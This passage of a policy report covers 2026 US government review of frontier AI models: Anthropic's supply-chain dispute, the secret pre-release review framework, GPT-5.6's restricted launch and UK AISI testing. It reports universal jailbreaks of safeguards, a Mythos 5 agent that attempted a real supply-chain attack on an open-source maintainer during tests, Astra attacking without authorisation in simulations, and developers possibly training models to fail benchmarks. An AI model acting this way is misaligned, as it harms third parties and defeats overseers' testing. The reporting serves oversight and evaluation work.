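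Going into December 2026, Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the president's ban, so civilian agencies could use Claude. But the designation under the 2018 act remained in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and the Defense Department could direct its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. The department had set itself a September 30 deadline for ending all activities involving the company.

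### Mythos on classified systems

While the lawsuits went on, other officials were working with Anthropic on Mythos. The company briefed several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and on April 17 Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from about that time, the NSA and NASA were beginning to use Mythos, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's order.

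Anthropic and US intelligence agencies also tested Mythos on some of the government's most sensitive computer systems. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, mentioned the tests at a hearing on June 11 and said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day.

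An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an exercise under Project Glasswing, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference matters because an intruder may be unable to reach a flaw, or may need several others to exploit it. CAISI's testers had run into this problem with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Neither Warner nor the official said how many systems the testers had tried, what access Mythos started with, or how much people helped it. Warner was repeating what he attributed to Rudd, and the official may have wanted to calm the public. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim and is consistent with the part of Warner's account that matters most to defenders, which is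 that Mythos found serious weaknesses very quickly.

Lin counted the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against the designation. She reasoned that officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to seek to work with Anthropic in sensitive settings. The government submitted no evidence to explain the contradiction. One possible explanation is that a supervised test requires much less trust than depending on a model in combat. British experts, for example, had examined Huawei's equipment without trusting the company.

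### When the dispute reached the specialists

Trump's order had already interrupted technical work in the spring. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Offices in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, removed the company's products from their systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether the classifier project stopped.

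In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 23 in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The NSA's director had reportedly described what Mythos could do. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so the designation that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend applied to it. At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was warning that frontier AI could soon accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

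The NSA was also evaluating Anthropic's fixes to Fable 5 that month. Specialists from the agency and the company could evidently keep working together while their superiors fought in court. But nothing they found gave either side a reason to compromise on the contract, and the designation could still end the agency's access to a model it had been using.

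## The voluntary federal review before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order meant to give the government a regular way of examining such models. He had rejected a draft on May 21, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited top AI executives.

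The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same. He said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### What the order set up

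Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.

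The order does not mention CAISI, the American office with the most experience testing models alongside developers' engineers, and assigns it no part in the new procedure. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, advises on the overall design through the commerce secretary, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either of them about which models are covered.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

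Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. This may be much earlier than the public release, which many accounts describe as the end point. A review of Anthropic's first Mythos model, for example, would have had to happen before the Glasswing partners received it in April.

Thirty days is probably enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests, but it leaves little time to fix any problems they reveal. In 2025 OpenAI and UK AISI spent about three months attacking and strengthening one set of safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government took 18 days to settle a dispute that started with a single reported technique. If testers found something similar in the third week of a review, the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead with a hurried fix. The order has no rule for this.

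The threshold also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The benchmarks do not measure safeguards either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably get the same score with their classifiers switched off, although Anthropic intended only Fable 5 for the public. The June dispute was about the classifiers. Government testers could examine them during the 30 days, but the order sets no standard for judging them.

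A separate part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for the software flaws that these models find, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. When several organisations search the same software with powerful models, the people who maintain it may receive many reports of one flaw, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real and get the most urgent patches out first. It does not review models, so waiting for it would not have given Anthropic a verdict on Fable 5.

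Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, warned companies that a court might subpoena the information they shared with the clearinghouse. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be very useful to anyone who stole it.

### How voluntary the review was

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence. This was legally compatible with the order because Lutnick relied on separate export-control powers. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing powers. Anthropic also could not have enforced section 3(c) in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

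The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promised that the administration would work "hand-in-hand" with American industry. Anthropic had let government researchers attack Fable 5 before its launch, but still lost the product three days after launching it. The order contains no safe harbour guaranteeing that a reviewed model can stay on the market. Taking part gives a company little legal protection, though officials may be less patient with companies that stay out when something goes wrong.

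Ropes & Gray had described a milder form of this pressure, in which joining a voluntary scheme becomes the expected standard of care once most of an industry has joined, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation. Meta soon faced similar pressure. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that on June 24 the White House was calling on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had.

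The word "voluntary" still meant something. The order has no penalty for staying out, and Lutnick acted against Anthropic after a report of a jailbreak, not because the company had refused a test. But companies had now seen how quickly the government could take a product away. Before the end of June, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, and its executives almost certainly thought of Fable 5 when they considered the request.

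### The August framework

In late July, companies still did not know exactly how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether they could really refuse, as Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the agencies had met the order's August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it.

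Officials briefed the companies at a staff-level meeting the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also names Microsoft as a participant in the process.

Reports differ on how much these companies had already seen. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that they had not yet seen the details. They may have commented on a draft and been waiting for the final text.

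The known contents of the framework mostly repeat the order: a preview of up to 30 days, a way to find out whether a model is covered, and terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Semafor expected the reviews to resemble the evaluations that the government was already doing. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. Although the framework is unclassified, an official said the administration would not necessarily publish it, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of the Axios report.

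At the August meeting, officials told the companies that they would keep the text private. They also announced plans for a public event to promote it, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported.

The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that his company had submitted its model Astra, and he called the process "productive". His comment was the only public account of that review, whereas the testers had published a full technical report on o1 in 2024.

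### The argument over secrecy

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* mentions two defences of the decision, national security and the likelihood that the framework will keep changing. How good the security argument is depends on which part of the review officials are hiding:

| Part of the review | Is it public? | What publication could risk |
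|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | No, classified | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn what worries the NSA |
| Threshold | No, classified | Developers could aim just below it |
| Results | Nobody has to publish them | Details could show attackers which models are most useful |
| Terms and procedure | No, though unclassified | Very little |
| Names of participants | Nobody has to disclose them | Very little |

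Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark's tasks. A developer who knew them could raise a model's score by training on them, or lower it by teaching the model to fail them. A task that copied a weakness in a real power grid would also be dangerous to publish. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works."

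Officials can keep the test tasks secret and still release some results. UK AISI published Claude's scores in 2024 while keeping most of its hacking challenges private. Officials could withhold a finding about an unrepaired flaw but publish the number of tasks, the overall score and how long the testers had.

Critics on both the left and the right objected to the framework. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were any good or see who had helped shape it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, compared it with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

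In September that group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations in asking the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The coalition also argued that Congress needed the text while considering its own AI rules.

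Secrecy could also discourage companies from taking part in the review. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. A company that was not invited has to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product on terms it has not read, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies would not take part.

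Review before release matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, so a review before release may be the only useful one. Officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal, but had barely spoken to their developers.

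### Checking the NSA's verdict

Errors are hard to correct when only one side can see the test. In a hypothetical test, the NSA uses 100 independent tasks and counts a model as covered if it solves at least 50. A model with a long-run success rate of 45 per cent on such tasks would have about an 18 per cent chance of being covered, and one with a rate of 55 per cent would have about a 13 per cent chance of falling short.

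The choice of testing rules can affect a model's result more than chance does. In CAISI's 2024 tests, o1 would have exceeded a 40 per cent threshold with ten attempts at each challenge, but not with one. The government decides how much of an assessment to share, so a company might never learn which rule put its model over the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside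 work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but it would give the NSA a second opinion without exposing the benchmark. The centres would be less convincing as neutral judges between a developer and the government, because the agencies whose tests they checked would also be their customers. Anthropic, which was in court against the Pentagon when the proposal came out, might not have seen a laboratory under a Pentagon contract as independent.

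The Federation's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. In June, officials and Anthropic each had their own idea of who could be trusted. With published criteria, they could have argued about whether the South Korean telecoms company on the Mythos list qualified.

The academics who negotiated with the NSA over cryptography papers got formally better terms than the 2026 order offers AI developers. Their published agreement let authors appeal, while the order provides for no appeal. The framework may provide for one, but only the participants know whether it does.

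### CAISI's staff and independence

The review also needs people who can carry it out. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If six companies each submitted four models a year for the full 30 days, the government would be examining about two models at any given time, not counting disputes, repairs or work on models already on sale.

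The NSA is far larger and would do part of this work, but it cannot easily replace people who have spent two years learning how developers build their safeguards, and CAISI has been losing staff. Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director within days. Chris Fall took over in the spring and led the agency during the Fable 5 dispute. He resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

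Testing also takes more work than it used to. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. He said there was still no standard process for this.

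In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A developer may want this for selfish reasons, since well-staffed testers are less likely to mistake a routine finding for a dangerous one.

By November CAISI had a new name, and its officials had new, informal instructions to report to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. Critics worried that the White House might change or soften the testers' findings to please the technology industry. The events of June suggest that an administration in a dispute with a company might also press its testers to find that company's model dangerous.

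In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration treats model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

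Others think CAISI may benefit from being nearer the president, because it could gain prominence and perhaps funding. This is plausible, since a small office inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and accurate tests are of little use if decision-makers see the results late or never. But CAISI had not received any such funding by November. Being nearer the president would be less worrying if CAISI still published its results, since anyone could then compare them with what officials did.

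### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding another group of testers, third-party evaluators, in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators who work inside a company could observe a model's development for months and might notice a weakness while it was still easy to fix, whereas the federal review offers at most 30 days near the end. However, the Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. Government researchers in a voluntary review face some of the same limits, but they can also draw on classified knowledge, as the nuclear specialists did when they helped Anthropic build its classifier. Officials also have more reason to trust their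 own staff. In June they rejected Anthropic's first repair on the advice of government testers, and they probably would not have approved it on the word of a firm working under an agreement with Anthropic.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. The standards were voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

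US administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on December 3. Each company promised that before the end of the year it would set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models and engage an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by then.

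Under this arrangement, the company hires an auditor who would mainly check whether its controls exist and work, while a government researcher in a joint session tries to reproduce a particular finding or break a particular fix. The announced controls also address a different danger, models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could meet every December deadline without testing for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported.

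In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would have once companies had their own internal and external evaluators. The December announcement did not answer that question, and none of its deadlines requires an auditor to share findings with CAISI or the NSA, or to let government researchers repeat the tests.

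## Who gets access first: GPT-5.6's approved customers and Britain's testers

In late June 2026, the US government had announced a voluntary review of frontier models but had not finished designing it. OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is Sol, and the White House asked it to start with a small group of customers. Three months later, officials asked for American agencies to examine new models before UK AISI did. They did not ask a company to withhold a model permanently in either case.

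### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the June request, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 24 Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

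OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected officials to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Kundu wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that it was unclear what criteria a customer had to meet.

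OpenAI complied, and the preview began on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the limit as a short-term step because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. The company wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, a milder description than Axios gave.

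The limit was much less disruptive than the June order against Fable 5, because no paying customer yet depended on GPT-5.6. Some early testers noticed, including Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat. He wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### What testers found before the launch

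According to one unnamed source who spoke to Axios, CAISI ran additional tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. When the models went on general release on July 9, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

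CAISI's contribution is unclear. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the models' tests and risks, has no CAISI results in its sections on hacking ability and outside safeguard testing, where all the government results are British. OpenAI's equivalent document for the previous model, GPT-5.5, listed cyber evaluations by both CAISI and UK AISI.

UK AISI tested Sol's hacking ability before the release. In one test, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if it was already inside and had been told to attack. The institute cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

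UK AISI also attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. The testers had inside access much like that of 2025 and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them.

This result matters for OpenAI's case for the release. The company worries less about a jailbreak that works on a single task, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and an attacker would struggle to find a new bypass for each one. With UK AISI's jailbreaks, an attacker would not need to. An ordinary attacker without UK AISI's inside access would have taken longer to find them, and OpenAI worked to block each one before the launch, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

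OpenAI's own automated search had found a universal jailbreak that initially succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. After further repairs, that jailbreak succeeded on none of them, but the British testers were finding other attacks.

### Evidence or the calendar

Altman told staff in a memo, which The Information reported on June 25, that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI released the models on July 9, two weeks after that report. When the preview began, OpenAI had said that the government supported a broader launch very soon, barring any concerns during the extra testing. The release would therefore go ahead by default, but the tests gave officials a chance to object. OpenAI was already expanding the preview internationally before July 9, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

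The date probably depended on a schedule, though a bad test result could have changed it. Lutnick's reported condition also depended partly on time, since every agency needed enough time to finish its tests. If officials knew what UK AISI had found, they can't have been waiting for proof that nobody could get past the safeguards. No public result from CAISI shows what they were waiting for.

Axios reported, citing a source, that the administration had approved the broad release of GPT-5.6, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026). A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official's statement fairly describes the June 2 order, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI spent two weeks selling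 its best model only to customers the government had approved.

OpenAI had said it wanted to replace this arrangement with a repeatable process. The August framework was meant to provide one, but its text is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether officials may still ask to approve individual customers.

### The request to test before Britain

On September 24 Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were an unnamed senior US official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said publicly only that UK AISI continued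 to work closely with the US government and both companies. There is therefore fairly good evidence that ONCD made the request, but its exact terms are unknown.

The American official said that testing in the United States first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, but Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. UK AISI had received several American models before their release in 2026, but American agencies may have started testing earlier each time. For example, the American agencies had seen GPT-5.6 about a month before the preview.

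The table shows the model access UK AISI is known to have had that year. The dates for the first two models come from the software developer Willison (2026), who follows the institute's publications.

| Model | When UK AISI had it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 30 | UK AISI's evaluation |
| GPT-5.5 | By April 30 | UK AISI's evaluation, which found it comparable to Mythos |
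| Claude Fable 5 | Before the June 9 launch | Anthropic's disclosure of progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before the July 9 release | Hacking and jailbreak results in OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | In late July, after its launch | UK AISI's report on unsanctioned actions during tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before its September release | UK AISI's results on simulated attacks, September 28 |
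| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not supplied as of late September | No British results |

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and noted that his staff had tested Astra before its release. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's report. Anthropic declined to comment on the ONCD request. It may have left UK AISI out because of that request or because of a broader limit on who could use the model.

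UK AISI published its Astra results four days after Politico's report. The tests concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. In simulations, Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra was already on the market when the results came out, so early access had helped the testers start sooner but had not given the public an early warning.

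### The security argument for going first

The American official reasoned that the government should secure its own systems before its partners receive a model. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers everyone who runs that software until they install a fix. Giving fewer people access in the meantime reduces the chance of theft or an accident. The risk is greater with testers than with ordinary customers, because testers often receive versions with weaker safeguards.

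One of UK AISI's tests had already gone wrong in late July, when a Mythos 5 agent attempted a real supply-chain attack. The agent created an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project, according to UK AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knew of no resulting harm. On October 1, UK AISI described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

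But this is a poor reason to single out foreign testers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular, a private security company it uses to evaluate models. American developers had similar accidents in their own tests that summer.

The head start also helps only if American agencies use it to find and fix flaws. British banks and hospitals run much of the same software and remain exposed while repairs begin in the United States. If the public release follows soon afterwards, UK AISI may have little time to warn them.

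### What testing in sequence costs

Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch, and each round of attack and repair takes a week. Two institutes working at the same time can each complete six rounds. If the American review takes the full 30 days that the June 2 order allows and the British have to wait for it to end, they are left with 12 days, enough for one round. The developer can then postpone the launch or let UK AISI finish testing after customers have the model. With GPT-5.6, the British testers reported their universal jailbreaks early enough for OpenAI to work on them before the public release.

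Testing in sequence can also leave officials with only one set of results when they make a decision. UK AISI, for example, made ten attempts with each model. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the network attack, a gap as large as seven successes to two would appear by luck about 7 per cent of the time. If a second institute got the same scores, the chance of a gap as large as the combined one would fall to about 0.4 per cent. UK AISI could get the same statistical benefit by running more attempts itself, but a mistake in its set-up could affect every attempt.

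Different testers also get different results. Irregular judged Sol's hacking ability to be about equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better, a much smaller improvement than UK AISI's network test suggested. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes another simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. That simulation alone would suggest that Astra was better behaved, but UK AISI's tests suggested the opposite on supply-chain attacks.

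A second institute can still check the first one's work later if it tests the same version, but this is difficult when the developer keeps making changes, as OpenAI did during the preview. If CAISI finds a weakness in June and UK AISI doesn't find it in July, the developer may have repaired it, or the British testers may have missed it. The developer could avoid this confusion by keeping the earlier version available. One advantage of testing in sequence is that a team that had no part in the first round can test the repair with techniques the developer hasn't prepared for.

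The institutes also lose the chance to correct each other's methods during testing, which they did in their joint tests of 2024. If the American results are classified, UK AISI may waste days on a faulty set-up that CAISI has already fixed. American officials, in turn, have to make their decision before the British results exist. For GPT-5.6, those results included the clearest public evidence that the safeguards still had serious gaps.

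### The reversal in October

The Trump administration dropped the request within three weeks, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarised by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

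Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, provided some support on the record when he announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models. Neither he nor the Telegraph's account, as Reuters relayed it, mentioned a technical finding that had changed anyone's mind. If the White House made the same request again, Britain still could not insist on receiving a model.

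## What studies find when opposed experts work together

Supporters of joint sessions often assume that people who examine the same evidence will come to agree. Psychologists have tried a similar approach to their own disputes, called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

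### The Linda experiments

In the early 1980s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an imaginary woman called Linda to their participants. She was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

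P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Kahneman and Tversky thought people rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because they were judging by resemblance, and she sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller. Later researchers asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, and the error disappeared when the same person judged both. Kahneman and Tversky replied that it came back when one group judged the bank tellers and another judged the feminist bank tellers.

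Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist in Berlin, suspected that the word "and" had misled participants. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, and some participants might similarly have counted all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. In his own test in Munich, the error disappeared when he wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

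Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to work together, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes what happened. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as covering both groups. Kahneman accepted it as a fair test. He predicted the error would survive the new wording, and Hertwig predicted it would not. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

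Each group of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers, an unrelated filler item. Hertwig and Kahneman had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig's removed the filler, while Kahneman's used five fillers and had students rank all the items before estimating.

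| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, joint design | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, Hertwig's proposal | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, Kahneman's proposal | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's position. The estimate for "and are" was 15.6 higher than the estimate for bank tellers alone, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. The error also appeared with the "who are" wording, which both men had expected to remove it. In the second experiment Hertwig's prediction came true, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. The error returned in the third, but the groups were smaller and the difference was only about twice its standard error.

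Nobody had predicted that an unrelated item, or filler, would matter so much. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that a filler makes people compare the items, but disagreed about the effect of that comparison. Kahneman thought it encouraged people to judge by stereotype, whereas they read a phrase carefully when it appeared on its own. He thought the first and third experiments conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the "and are" phrase almost unchanged. An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

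Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome it. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed, but that a collaboration could succeed without theoretical agreement if it produced surprising results and new questions to test.

Two decades later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Participants again made the error about Linda, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation. Participants did not make the error about a second character, James, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

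#### The rules they recommended

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman also published a protocol based on their experience. Under it, the opponents should name results that would change their minds at least a little, and the arbiter should write these down so that nobody can later misremember them. The opponents should expect the first study to be inconclusive and let each side propose another. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

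They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had already used a similar one with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### How often opponents change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, often that they had learned when each theory held. No one said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

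Most respondents thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one. People whose collaborations collapsed might have answered differently.

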